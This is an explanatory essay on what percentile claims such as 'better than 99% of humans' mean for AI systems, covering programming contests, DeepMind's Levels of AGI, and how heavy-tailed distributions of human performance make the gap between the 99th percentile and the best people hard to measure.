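# What counts as superhuman when human skill distributions are heavy-tailed

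## Percentiles, long tails and the uses of "superhuman"

Researchers and companies often describe an AI system's ability by the share of people it outperforms. They might say that a model writes code better than 99% of programmers, or that it scores above 90% of the people who sat an exam. These figures are percentiles, which give the share of a stated group that scores below a given result. Percentiles are popular because readers can follow them without knowing the test, and because they put chess, essay writing and accounting on a single scale from 0 to 100.

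*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) provides a typical example. It reports that an early version of o3 reached a rating of 2724, the 99.8th percentile, on Codeforces, a website that hosts live programming contests and rates entrants much as chess federations rate players. The percentile doesn't show how much better the top 0.2% are or who makes up the other 99.8%, and neither does a headline that reads "better than 99% of humans". According to the paper's appendix, the very best human competitors "remain much stronger than o3", with solve rates above 85%. The comparison group consists of active Codeforces participants, who are much stronger competitors than programmers at large.

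A percentile measures rank, not distance, so it can hide large differences in rating near the top. In OpenAI's figures, going from o1-preview to o1 added 415 rating points and raised the percentile from the 62nd to the 89th. Going from o1-ioi, a version of o1 tuned for contests, to o3 added 510 points, a larger gain, but raised the percentile only from the 98th to the 99.8th.

The top humans have since lost their lead. The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo bring together twelve of the world's best competitive programmers. In 2025 Przemysław Dębiak won the division for open-ended problems, narrowly ahead of an OpenAI model. In July 2026 an OpenAI system beat all twelve finalists in both divisions, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), and it solved two algorithmic problems that none of the humans solved. The Decoder's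 *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) notes that this was an exhibition match at an event OpenAI sponsored. On a percentile scale, the whole gap between o3's result and the 2026 result falls within the last fifth of a point.

### The Levels of AGI

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper first circulated in 2023, is the clearest attempt to build a full scale out of percentiles. It proposed "Levels of AGI", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Morris and colleagues thought people were arguing past each other about whether AGI had arrived, and they wanted to replace the single threshold with a series of stages. They based the idea on the standard levels of driving automation, which gave engineers and regulators a shared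 vocabulary for self-driving cars. The levels of AGI were meant to provide a similar vocabulary for comparing models, assessing risks and tracking progress.

The framework rates a system on its generality, which is the range of tasks it can handle, and its performance, which is how well it does them compared with people. The percentiles apply to performance. The right-hand column gives some of the paper's own examples of narrow systems, which are built for one task or a small set of tasks.

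| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | the chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo |
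| 5: Superhuman | "outperforms 100% of humans" | the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, the chess engine Stockfish |

A general system has to reach the threshold on most cognitive tasks to earn a level, and one that reaches level 5 is called artificial superintelligence. "Levels of AGI" leaves open what share of tasks counts as "most" and leaves building a test to others. It placed ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1 as of September 2023, with no general system at any higher level. It associates mass job displacement with the Expert level, and many of the worries about human extinction with Exceptional and above.

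Morris and colleagues criticized an older definition of AGI, as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, for not specifying which people it meant. In their own definition, percentiles above level 1 refer to a sample of adults who possess the relevant skill. For English writing, the sample would be adults who are literate and fluent in English. This is a low bar that excludes people who cannot do the task at all but includes everyone who can do it passably. If a billion adults can write English, ten million of them are at or above the 99th percentile, and most of those ten million don't write well enough to be paid for it.

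"Levels of AGI" does not apply this standard very strictly. It rates DALL-E 2 as Expert because the model makes better images than most people can draw, but that compares it with people in general rather than with the 90th percentile of those who can draw. Deep Blue's rating, by contrast, seems low. It beat the reigning world champion in 1997, yet it is placed on level 4, the 99th-percentile level, below Stockfish, which no human can hope to beat. The paper describes its placements as approximate, but level 4 is still broad enough to include both a strong amateur and a world champion.

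Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso". A footnote in the 2025 revision renames it "Exceptional", describing this as a better fit, which seems right, since virtuosos are much rarer than one skilled adult in a hundred. The footnote credits the new name to Google DeepMind's safety plan. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) used level 4 to decide which systems to prepare for and left the novel risks of superintelligence to future work, so the plan stops roughly at the step from the 99th percentile to "everyone". A system that reaches level 4 is already near the edge of what the plan covers if the best people are only slightly better than the 99th percentile, but there may be a lot of room left if they are far better.

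DeepMind has since changed the comparison group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) still grades a system by the percentage of people it outperforms, now on each of ten mental faculties such as memory, reasoning and attention. But it proposes comparing the system with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of a US high-school degree. The paper says that a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would match almost anyone in the sample, but that no practical sample is likely to contain the full range of human ability. Requiring the system to match the best person in the sample would be a somewhat stronger test, but the maximum depends on who happens to be in the sample, and the uncertainty around it is hard to quantify.

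Other definitions use a single reference person instead of a population. *A Definition of AGI* sets the target at the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult", and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. These scores measure how far a model has come towards that adult's abilities. They are not percentiles, so 57% does not mean that GPT-5 outperforms 57% of adults.

### What people mean by "superhuman"

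Level 5 is one of the stricter uses of "superhuman". In research on language models, the word long meant something far weaker. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined where the human scores in popular language tests came from. One of these tests, SuperGLUE, consists of ten tasks in understanding English, and the best systems had passed the human score on six of them. For most of the tasks, the humans were online pieceworkers. Typically, five of them answered each of 100 sample questions and the majority answer counted as the human one, while the machines took the full test. On one reading task, the average pay was $3.60 an hour. The paper contrasts this with tests elsewhere in the field, where Deep Blue had to face Garry Kasparov and Watson had to face the two most famous champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. A program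 that outscores hurried and badly paid workers may be better than the average person at the task, but its lead may also reflect how little reason the workers had to try hard.

A stricter standard than beating the average person is beating most people, though the size of the majority varies. In its persuasion tests, OpenAI counted anything above the 95th percentile as clearly superhuman. A further standard is comparison with professionals. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI models, hired twelve junior accountants to do simplified accounting tasks. Their accuracy ranged from 0% to about 90% and averaged about 37%, while the model Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all twenty of its attempts. Barton fairly concludes that frontier models now beat junior accountants, "even the best one in our study". The study does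 not show that they beat the best accountant, because the best of twelve people picked at random from a group stands on average at about the 92nd percentile of that group, and this group was juniors. The model might well beat senior accountants too, but the study cannot show this because it tested only juniors, and a perfect score does not reveal how much harder a task the model could do.

Strict uses of "superhuman" are also inconsistent. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of an online essay, uses "super-human" for a general system that performs essentially all cognitive tasks at or above the level of top human experts, and reserves "superintelligence" for something beyond that. Morris and colleagues count a superhuman general system as a superintelligence already. The essay's summary table also relaxes "top human expert" to "expert", which is a much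 larger group.

The word "superhuman" is best reserved for a system that does better at a task than the best human under stated conditions. Any weaker claim needs a stated comparison group, as in "better than the average radiologist" or "better than most adults". How much weaker the claim is depends on how much people differ at the task. *Keep the Future Human* denies that "human level" exists, because people are "very, very different" in their ability to do any given kind of cognitive work.

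### Height, wealth and the shape of a tail

A score distribution shows how common each score is in a group. A person's percentile is the share of the group who scored lower. Within a group, percentiles depend only on rank, so if the top scorer doubles her score, nobody's percentile changes, including hers. Changing the comparison group, known as the baseline population, can change everyone's percentile even if nobody has got better or worse.

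Height is the usual example of a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which most people are near the average and results far from it are extremely rare. Suppose men's heights follow a bell curve with an average of 175 cm and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 7 cm. Then about one man in 60 is taller than 190 cm, one in 5,600 is taller than 200 cm, and one in 3.5 million is taller than 210 cm. Each further 10 cm reduces the proportion by a larger factor. The 99th percentile is about 191 cm. The tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, had a pituitary disorder and reached 272 cm, less than one and a half times the 99th percentile.

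A household in the United States needs somewhat more than ten million dollars to reach the 99th percentile of wealth, but the largest fortunes run to hundreds of billions, more than ten thousand times as much. Someone who knows only that a household is richer than 99% of households therefore has very little idea how rich it is, whereas knowing only that a man is taller than 99% of men is usually enough to guess his height to within a few centimetres.

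A coin game illustrates how the two shapes arise. Each player flips a coin ten times, winning a dollar for heads and losing one for tails. The wins and losses add, so the totals cluster around zero, and with many players their distribution looks much like a bell curve. Suppose instead that heads doubles a player's money and tails halves it. About nine players in ten still finish with between a sixteenth of their stake and sixteen times it, but one in 1,024 finishes with 1,024 times the stake. These results are close to a lognormal distribution, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm is normal. Its graph has a hump at the low end and a long slope to the right. It often arises when many factors multiply, for instance when a job requires several abilities at once and a weakness in one reduces the value of the others.

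A power law, or Pareto distribution, can have a longer tail still. The share of people above a level x falls as x to the power of minus alpha, where alpha is the tail exponent. This means that the same fraction of the people above any level in the tail are also above twice that level. The fraction is a half when alpha is 1, a quarter when alpha is 2 and an eighth when alpha is 3, so a smaller alpha puts more people at extreme levels. Under a bell curve, the fraction shrinks rapidly with each doubling, and almost nobody is left after a few.

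The lognormal and the power law are both heavy-tailed, meaning that their upper tails fall off more slowly than an exponential curve. On an exponential curve, each equal step up in skill removes the same fraction of the people who remain. In a heavy tail, far enough out, each step removes a smaller fraction than the one before, so extreme results are far more common than a bell curve predicts.

Whether skill at programming or persuasion is distributed more like height or more like wealth is an empirical question on which researchers disagree. Some percentile claims assume an answer. In July 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 announced in *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026) that GPT-5.6 was smarter than 99% of humans, based on its score of 136 on an offline IQ test run by the website Tracking AI. The percentage came from the human IQ distribution rather than from a direct comparison with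 people. On the usual scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a score of 136 does beat about 99.2% of people. But test makers construct that scale so that scores follow a bell curve in the reference population, which means IQ scores will be distributed like height however unequal people's underlying abilities are.

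## What a percentile leaves out when the upper tail is long

If the shape of a distribution is known, a quantile function can convert a percentile back into a score. Let p be the share of people who score higher, so that p is 0.01 at the 99th percentile and 0.000001 for the one-in-a-million person.

On a normal distribution, the formula is

score = mean + z(p) × standard deviation

where z(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a score must be for only a share p of people to exceed it. There is no simple expression for z, but any statistics program will compute it. It is 2.33 at the 99th percentile and 4.75 for one person in a million. The formula for a lognormal distribution has the same z in an exponent:

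score = median × e^(sigma × z(p))

Sigma is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the score. If sigma is 1, each unit increase in z multiplies the score by e, or about 2.7, whereas on a bell curve it would add a fixed number of points.

For a power law whose lowest possible score is m, the share of people above a score x is (m/x)^alpha. Setting this share equal to p and solving for x gives the formula that Charpentier and Flachaire (2019), in *Pareto models for risk management*, use to estimate extreme losses for insurers:

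score = m / p^(1/alpha)

With m at 1 and alpha at 2, the score is just one divided by the square root of p.

| Percentile | People above | Normal (mean 100, standard deviation 15) | Lognormal (median 1, sigma 1) | Power law (minimum 1, alpha 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 1 in 2 | 100 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 90th | 1 in 10 | 119 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 99th | 1 in 100 | 135 | 10.2 | 10 |
| 99.9th | 1 in 1,000 | 146 | 22 | 32 |
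| 99.9999th | 1 in 1,000,000 | 171 | 116 | 1,000 |

The columns are in different units, so it makes more sense to compare distances within a column than numbers across a row. On the bell curve, the 99th percentile is 35 points above the median and the one-in-a-million person is another 36 points up, so the 99th percentile is about halfway from the median to the one-in-a-million person. It is 8% of the way on the lognormal and less than 1% on the power law. An AI system that scores exactly at the 99th percentile outperforms 99% of people in all three cases. The "Exceptional" level of Morris and colleagues, which starts at that percentile, would include both a result of 10 and a result of 900 on this power law.

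The lognormal and the power law almost agree up to the 99th percentile, but at one in a million they differ by a factor of nearly nine. A study of a few hundred people would have great trouble telling them apart, though they imply very different things about the best people in a large country. 80,000 Hours (2021), a career-advice non-profit, reviewed data on performance in many fields and called telling them apart "notoriously difficult". Lognormals usually seemed to fit somewhat better, but the data were often not enough to decide between the two.

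The label "heavy-tailed" also gives little information about how far apart the top scores are. A lognormal is heavy-tailed whatever its sigma, but with a sigma of 0.1 the 99th percentile is only 1.26 times the median and the one-in-a-million score only 1.6 times, which is not very different from a bell curve. The spread also varies widely among power laws. From the 99th percentile to one in a million, scores rise 22-fold when alpha is 3, 100-fold when it is 2 and about 460-fold when it is 1.5.

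### How good the people above the cut are

A system at the 99th percentile still loses to one person in a hundred. How good are those people on average?

On a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, people above the 99th percentile average 140, only 5 points, or about a third of a standard deviation, above the cutoff. The gap shrinks as the cutoff rises, from 7 points at the 90th percentile to 4 at the 99.9th and 3 at the one-in-a-million mark. Knowing that someone is above a high cutoff is therefore almost as good as knowing their score.

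In a power law, by contrast, the scores above any cut also follow a power law, with the same alpha and with the cut as the new minimum. If the original minimum is m and the cut is c, the share of people above c who also exceed some higher score x is (m/x)^alpha divided by (m/c)^alpha, which simplifies to (c/x)^alpha.

To get their average, start from c and add the area under the curve (c/x)^alpha from c upwards, since the average of a positive quantity equals the total area under the curve of shares exceeding each level. That area is c/(alpha − 1), so

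average above the cut = c × alpha / (alpha − 1)

With an alpha of 2, people above any cutoff score average twice that score. Those above the 99th percentile average 20, those above the 99.9th average 63, and those beyond the one-in-a-million mark average 2,000. However high the cutoff, scores above it don't cluster just past it. If alpha is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average, and the average of a sample tends to keep rising as more people join it.

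The lognormal in the table lies between these two cases. The people above its 90th percentile average 1.8 times the cut, and this multiple falls to 1.5 at the 99th percentile and 1.2 at one in a million. The gap in raw score between that average and the cut still grows, because the cut rises much faster than the multiple falls.

Insurers have long used the same quantity, because a company that covers losses above a threshold needs to know how far above it they tend to go. Demographers call it remaining life expectancy. *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots* (2009) examines the standard way to draw it, with the threshold on the horizontal axis and the average excess over it on the vertical axis. The plot slopes down for a bell curve, is flat for an exponential curve, and is a rising straight line for a power law. Only the generalized Pareto distributions, a family that includes both the power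 law and the exponential, produce a straight line.

The average above a cut also gives the share of the total that the top people account for. Suppose the scores are papers written or dollars raised, so that adding them up makes sense. The top share p of people starts at a score of m / p^(1/alpha), and their average is alpha / (alpha − 1) times that. The average of the whole population is alpha / (alpha − 1) times m. Multiplying p by the ratio of the two averages cancels nearly everything and leaves

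share of the total = p^(1 − 1/alpha)

| Alpha | Average above any cut | Share held by the top 10% | Share held by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 times the cut | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 2 times the cut | 32% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 3 times the cut | 46% | 22% |
| 1.1 | 11 times the cut | 81% | 66% |

The 80/20 rule, by which a fifth of the people hold four fifths of the total, corresponds to an alpha of about 1.16. The rule comes from Vilfredo Pareto's observation about land ownership in Italy. Taleb and Douady (2014) point out in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* that the rule can be applied again to the top fifth, and then to the top fifth of those, until the top 1% hold about 53% of the total.

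80,000 Hours recommends reporting shares of this kind instead of arguing over which named curve fits best. This seems sensible, since a top share doesn't depend on the choice of curve and most readers can understand it. *How much does performance differ between people?*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports top 1% shares from 4% to over 80% in the fields where it found heavy tails. In a pure power law, those shares would correspond to alphas of about 3.3 and 1.05.

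### Does the tail belong to the skill or to the unit?

The same calculation for the bell curve in the first table gives the top 1% about 1.4% of all the points. That figure is meaningless if the points are IQ points, because adding different people's IQ points together makes no sense and the average of 100 is a convention. If test makers had set the average at 1,000 and kept the standard deviation at 15, the top 1% would have almost exactly 1% of the points, even with the same people and the same answers.

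A serious objection to the whole comparison is that a change of unit can alter the shape of the distribution without changing anyone's percentile, as long as it keeps people in the same order. If scores follow the power law with a minimum of 1 and an alpha of 2, the share of people whose score has a natural logarithm above y is the share who score above e^y, which is e^(−2y). The logarithms therefore follow an exponential curve, which is not heavy-tailed. The average excess over a cut equals the cut itself for the original scores, but for their logarithms it is 0.5 wherever the cut is. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026), a study of power outages, takes logarithms to turn heavy-tailed outage counts into light-tailed data.

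Another change of unit produces a bell curve. The first table gives the conversion, in which a power-law score of 10 becomes 135, 1,000 becomes 171, and every score in between is converted the same way. *Semi-tail Units* (2025), a statistics paper, calls this quantile standardization, and it works for any pair of continuous distributions. It keeps the scores in order but changes the shape of their distribution, and it can also turn the bell curve into the power law. The best performer scores a hundred times as high as someone at the 99th percentile on the power-law scale and 36 points higher on the bell-curve scale, though nothing about either person has changed. Someone who likes percentiles could conclude that rank is the only real information in the scores and that the long tail was an artefact of the scale.

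*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), the classic account of what measurement scales can support, sorts scales by the operations that produce them and by the changes that leave their information intact. Narens (1981) sets out the rules for three of Stevens's types. An ordinal scale allows any change that preserves order. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, allows a new zero and a new step size. A ratio scale, such as length, allows only multiplication by a positive constant, as in converting metres to feet. A claim that one person is a hundred times better than another needs a ratio scale, and so does alpha. Squaring every score in the table's power law would preserve the order but halve alpha to 1, making the average infinite.

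The objection is right about ordinal scales, but some human abilities can be measured in units that have a meaning nobody chose for statistical convenience. One person who writes twenty papers produces as many as twenty people who write one each, and a fundraiser who brings in $100,000 raises as much as a hundred who bring in $1,000 each. An analyst can take the logarithm of the donations, but the charity still spends dollars. A long tail in such units is therefore a fact about the world. The same is true of problems solved, as long as the problems are worth about the same.

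This reply is limited because papers and donations measure output, which also reflects time, opportunity and luck, so a long tail in papers need not mean a long tail in skill. Some performances also have two natural units, and the same gap can look small in one and large in the other. Suppose one accountant gets 99% of cases right and another gets 99.9%. Their accuracy differs by less than one percentage point, but the first handles 100 cases per mistake and the second handles 1,000. Accuracy cannot have a long upper tail because it stops at 100%, while cases per mistake has no upper limit. Neither unit is artificial, because the two accountants are nearly interchangeable when mistakes are easy to fix but not when a single mistake can ruin a company.

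Chess has the same ambiguity. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as many game points. Suppose ratings in some club system follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 300. A 99th-percentile player is then 698 rating points above the average, and a one-in-a-million player is 1,426 above it, about twice as far. Against an average opponent, the 99th-percentile player would score about 56 points for each point the opponent scored, and the one-in-a-million player would score about 3,700. The same games therefore produce ratings with a thin tail and score ratios with a long one.

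IQ doesn't have even one natural unit. The normal column of the first table is the usual IQ scale, which test makers fit to a bell curve, so IQ data alone can't show whether the person at 171 is slightly or enormously more intelligent than the person at 135. The economists Bond and Lang make the same complaint about school tests. They argue that economists usually treat test scores like temperatures, when the scores give only an order and any order-preserving rescaling might be equally valid.

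One solution is to convert scores into something that has a natural unit. In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang replace each score with the average amount of education that pupils with that score in that grade eventually completed. On the ordinary scale, the gap between black and white pupils in the United States grows rapidly in the early school years, above all in reading. On the education scale, after a correction for measurement error, the gap is large from the start and roughly constant. The correction accounts for some of this difference, but the example still shows how much a result can depend on the choice of scale, which most readers never notice.

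The method could work for a programming test by replacing each score with, say, the value of the software that people with that score go on to write. But it doesn't work for superhuman performance, because there are no human outcomes to attach to scores above the best human's.

When researchers have no unit to borrow, they can still check which conclusions survive a change of scale. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) recommends that analysts of wellbeing surveys report this routinely. The finding that a model outscored 99% of the people tested would survive, but the finding that its lead over the average person doubled might not.

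### Few people and low ceilings

Even with a good unit of measurement, the upper tail is the hardest part of a distribution to measure. A study of 1,000 people has about ten above the 99th percentile and one above the 99.9th, so researchers have little data on how far ahead the best people are.

The usual way to estimate alpha for a power law is Hill's estimator. It divides each score above a chosen cut by the cut, averages the logarithms of the results and inverts that average. This works because the logarithm of a power-law score is exponentially distributed, as above, with an average excess of 1/alpha over the logarithm of the cut. Charpentier and Flachaire give the estimator's standard error as alpha divided by the square root of the number of people above the cut.

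Suppose the true alpha is 2 and a researcher tests 10,000 people, which leaves about 100 above the 99th percentile. The standard error is 0.2, so estimates will typically fall between 1.6 and 2.4. If the 99th percentile is at 10, the one-in-a-million person is at about 460 if alpha is 2.4 and about 3,200 if alpha is 1.6. With 1,000 people tested, the range is roughly 0.8 to 3.2, and at the low end the average is infinite.

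Using a lower cut brings in more people but can badly bias the estimate, because, as Charpentier and Flachaire note, real data often follow a power law only at the extreme top, perhaps above the 99.9th percentile. In their simulations, Hill's estimator could be substantially biased when the cut was too low. A more flexible curve fitted better but had a very wide margin of error. With a few hundred test-takers, it is hard to get a precise estimate without risking substantial bias.

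Measuring the top share directly, without estimating alpha, doesn't avoid the problem. Taleb and Douady simulated samples from a power law with an alpha of 1.1, where the top 1% hold 66% of the total. The measured share averaged 41% in samples of 1,000 and still only 61% in samples of 100 million. Most samples miss the largest results because they are so rare, and the few samples that include them can't offset the low estimates because no share can exceed 100%. Averaging the top shares from many small studies therefore tends to give a lower figure than pooling their data. The bias is weak once alpha is near 2, so it matters most in fields where a few people far outperform everyone else, which are also the fields where a percentile leaves out the most.

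When alpha is uncertain, using a single best guess can also understate the top's share. If alpha is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, the expected share of the top 1% is about 30%, while the midpoint of 1.5 would give only 22%.

Tests add a problem, the ceiling effect, that testing more people cannot fix. Suppose the power-law population from the first table takes a test that cannot record anything above 10. Everyone in the top 1% gets a 10, including the one-in-a-million person who would have got 1,000, and the apparent share of the top 1% falls from 10% to just over 5%. Any other tail beyond 10 would have produced the same scores, so the results are equally compatible with a population in which nobody is much better than 10.

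A ceiling of 10 on the test barely changes the percentiles. Someone who scored 3.2 is still at the 90th percentile, and everyone with full marks is at the 99th, since 99% of people scored lower. Anyone who reads only percentiles can therefore easily miss the ceiling. An AI system that could score 10,000 without the ceiling would also get a 10, and would share the 99th percentile with people a thousand times worse. Claude Opus 5's perfect score on Mercor's accounting tasks has this problem.

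Scores can become uninformative well before they reach the maximum. A person who slips on average once in a hundred questions will get full marks on a 100-question test about 37% of the time. Someone ten times as reliable will do so about 90% of the time. The two will often get the same mark in a single sitting, and when their marks differ, it is by one or two careless errors. An examiner would need several hundred questions of the same kind, or fewer but much harder ones, to tell them apart with any confidence.

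IQ tests have a milder form of the problem. If a test maker sets the scale using 2,000 people, about two of them should score above 146. Scores much higher than that depend on the assumed bell curve, because almost nobody in the sample scored that high.

Some tasks limit how well anyone can do, whatever test is used. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no machine will ever do better. For most work that people care about, the ceiling comes from the test, and a test without a maximum score removes it. One division of the AtCoder finals uses open-ended problems of this kind, where a better solution always earns more points until someone finds the best possible one. The organizers still have to decide how many points a given improvement is worth, and a different formula could make the winner's lead on a problem look much larger or smaller without changing the ranking.

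## How unequal human performance is

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists who studied work assumed that job performance follows a bell curve, and they often made their data fit one. Some told raters to spread their scores along a normal distribution. If one employee made an outsized share of a firm's sales, the usual advice was to drop that person from the data or cut the figure to something more "reasonable", such as three standard deviations above the average. *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) argues that these habits hid the real shape of performance. Because raters had so often forced their scores into a bell curve, it uses results such as publications, award nominations, election wins and home runs instead of supervisors' ratings.

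"The Best and the Rest" (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) fitted a normal curve and a Pareto curve to each of 198 samples, which covered 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes in total. It compared the fits using the chi-square statistic. To calculate this, people are grouped into bins by their results. For each bin, the difference between the actual number of people and the number the curve predicts is squared, then divided by the predicted number. Chi-square is the sum across all bins, and a lower sum means a better fit.

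For their largest group, O'Boyle and Aguinis counted the articles that 490,185 researchers in 54 fields had published in their field's top five journals between January 2000 and June 2009. Each researcher had at least one. In agriculture, 25,006 researchers averaged 1.91 articles, with a standard deviation of 2.54. On a normal curve, about 35 of them would have ten or more, but 460 did. The Pareto curve fitted better than the normal curve in all 54 fields.

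The Pareto curve also fit better than the normal curve in all 42 samples of entertainers. Of 3,313 people nominated for a Grammy, 64 had more than ten nominations, compared with about five expected under a normal curve. Among politicians, where performance meant winning elections or staying in office, the Pareto curve fit better in only 31 of 42 samples. The eleven exceptions were all snapshots of a single legislature with fewer than 200 members. The Pareto curve fit clearly better for longer records. For example, 173 members of the US House of Representatives had served more than 13 terms, compared with at most 13 people expected under a normal curve.

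O'Boyle and Aguinis concluded that individual performance follows a power law. Marritt recounts in *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think* that the claim then spread into personnel management, where it became the principle that companies should rethink pay around a few far superior workers.

### Beating a bell curve

These samples are clearly not normal, but a normal curve was never plausible for them. The one fitted to agriculture would give more than a fifth of authors a negative number of articles. In a review of methods for comparing heavy-tailed distributions, Spain and colleagues objected more generally that a power law can fit better than a normal curve without being the right distribution. To support a power law, researchers also have to test it against other skewed distributions, especially the lognormal.

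The chi-square figures support this objection. In agriculture, the misfit was about 315 trillion for the normal curve and about 20,000 for the Pareto curve. A single author with about 25 articles could produce most of the first number, because the normal curve predicts almost nobody that far out, and dividing by a number that close to zero gives an enormous result. The second number also indicates a very poor fit, since a curve that described the data would have a chi-square roughly equal to the number of bins.

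A rough calculation from the published average shows that the power law overestimates the highest article counts in agriculture. An exponential curve starting at one article and averaging 1.91 would put about 32 authors at ten or more, which is no better than the normal curve's prediction. A power law with the same start and average puts about 400 authors there, close to the real 460. But it also predicts that about one author would have 500 or more articles in those five journals in nine and a half years. That author alone would raise the standard deviation above 3, but the reported figure is 2.54.

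The counts therefore look like a power law up to moderately high numbers and then fall faster than a power law would. A lognormal and a power law with an exponential cutoff can both have this shape, but O'Boyle and Aguinis did not test either one. A curve with an exponential cutoff starts out as a power law, but an exponential decline increasingly dominates it.

### Samples that contain only the top

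Beck, Beatty and Sackett suspected that the extreme skew came from the choice of measures. In *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014), they set out seven criteria that a measure must meet to show how job performance is distributed. It should reflect what people do, add up many separate actions, and cover the full range of workers and the full range of performance. It should also cover a fixed period, compare people in comparable jobs, and be free of distortion by incentives, such as a quota that leads people to stop working once they have met it.

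Many of the 2012 samples have several flaws. A list of Grammy nominees leaves out every musician who was never nominated, and nominations are judges' decisions, which measure a musician's work only indirectly. Career totals mix people who lasted two seasons with people who lasted twenty. The publication data cover a fixed period, but they exclude everyone who published nothing in the top five journals, which is probably the most common result.

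Beck and colleagues also showed that sampling only the top of a normal curve produces a skewed sample. Among people above the 99th percentile, half are within about 0.25 standard deviations of the cutoff, while the top 1% of that group are at least 1.39 standard deviations above it. A chart of the group has a tall column on the left and a long slope to the right, even though the full population is symmetrical.

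This explains skew much better than it explains a power law. In the slice just described, the threshold for the top 1% is 5.6 times as far above the cut as the median person. The ratio would be 6.6 for an exponential curve and about 22 for a power law with an alpha of 2. The top of a bell curve is therefore easy to mistake for an exponential, but not for a power law. The objection is strongest for samples with a moderate tail, and much weaker for fields where the best people have hundreds of times the typical result.

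When Beck and colleagues looked at measures that met their criteria, they found distributions much closer to normal. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) cites one example, the number of publications by psychologists without tenure in departments with research-oriented doctoral programmes. But these psychologists are also a selected group. Such departments dismiss people who publish too little, which removes the bottom of the distribution, and few people can build up an extreme total before tenure. Joo and colleagues add that a star researcher may work at a less research-intensive university because it offered a special deal, so sampling only certain departments can miss some of the best people in a field.

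### Seven candidate curves

Aguinis, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, helped revise its conclusion five years later. He and his new co-authors analysed 229 samples covering about 625,000 people. Of these, 185 came from the 2012 study, so the result changed more because of the method than because of new data. The new samples were 12 from the film industry and 32 from more ordinary jobs, including bank tellers, typists and grocery checkers.

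Joo and colleagues compared seven curves rather than two, which makes 21 pairs. For each pair, they calculated how probable each curve made the observed data and tested whether the difference could be due to chance. They eliminated any curve that clearly lost a comparison. If several remained, they first favored the curve with fewer adjustable parameters where one curve was a special case of another, and then the curve that could take on fewer shapes.

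The table adds up their sample-by-sample results. "Exponential-type" covers the plain exponential and the power law with a cutoff. "Normal-type" covers the normal distribution and the Weibull, a flexible curve that is often close to symmetrical. They also tested the Poisson, a distribution for counts, but it was not the best fit for any sample.

| Group | Samples | Power law | Lognormal | Exponential-type | Normal-type | Undetermined |
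|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 54 | 3 | 9 | 35 | 0 | 7 |
| Entertainers | 53 | 2 | 0 | 47 | 1 | 3 |
| Politicians | 38 | 0 | 2 | 31 | 3 | 2 |
| Athletes | 52 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Other jobs | 32 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| All | 229 | 5 | 13 | 171 | 19 | 21 |

Exponential-type curves fit best in 75% of the samples and the pure power law in 2%. Neither exponential-type curve is heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because far enough out both fall at least as fast as an exponential, but both are much more unequal than a normal curve. On an exponential curve, the 99th percentile is about 30% of the way from the median to the one-in-a-million person, compared with about half on a normal curve and 8% on the lognormal used earlier. If most human output has this shape, a system at the 99th percentile is still far below the best people, but not by the hundredfold gap that a power law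 can imply.

The 75% figure is less reliable than it looks because it depends heavily on the tie-breaking rules. On the statistical test alone, 59% of the samples were undetermined, 31% had exponential-type tails and 10% had some other shape. The test alone identified a best-fitting distribution in only 13 of the 54 research fields. This was the lognormal in nine fields, including mathematics, statistics and genetics, the power law with a cutoff in three, and the pure power law in one.

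The last rule works against the lognormal. In agriculture, the test ruled out neither the lognormal nor the power law with a cutoff, and Joo and colleagues chose the cutoff because they class the lognormal as more flexible. Yet by their own description, the tail of the cutoff curve can be anything from as heavy as a lognormal's to lighter than an exponential's, so it seems quite flexible too. They defend the rule with a simulation in which all three steps together identified the right curve 91% of the time, against 58% without the last rule. This is good evidence that the procedure can identify the right curve when the data exactly follow one of the seven candidates, but real publication counts may not. For research, the fairest reading is that the tail is roughly lognormal or a power law with a cutoff, and that the data are rarely enough to tell which.

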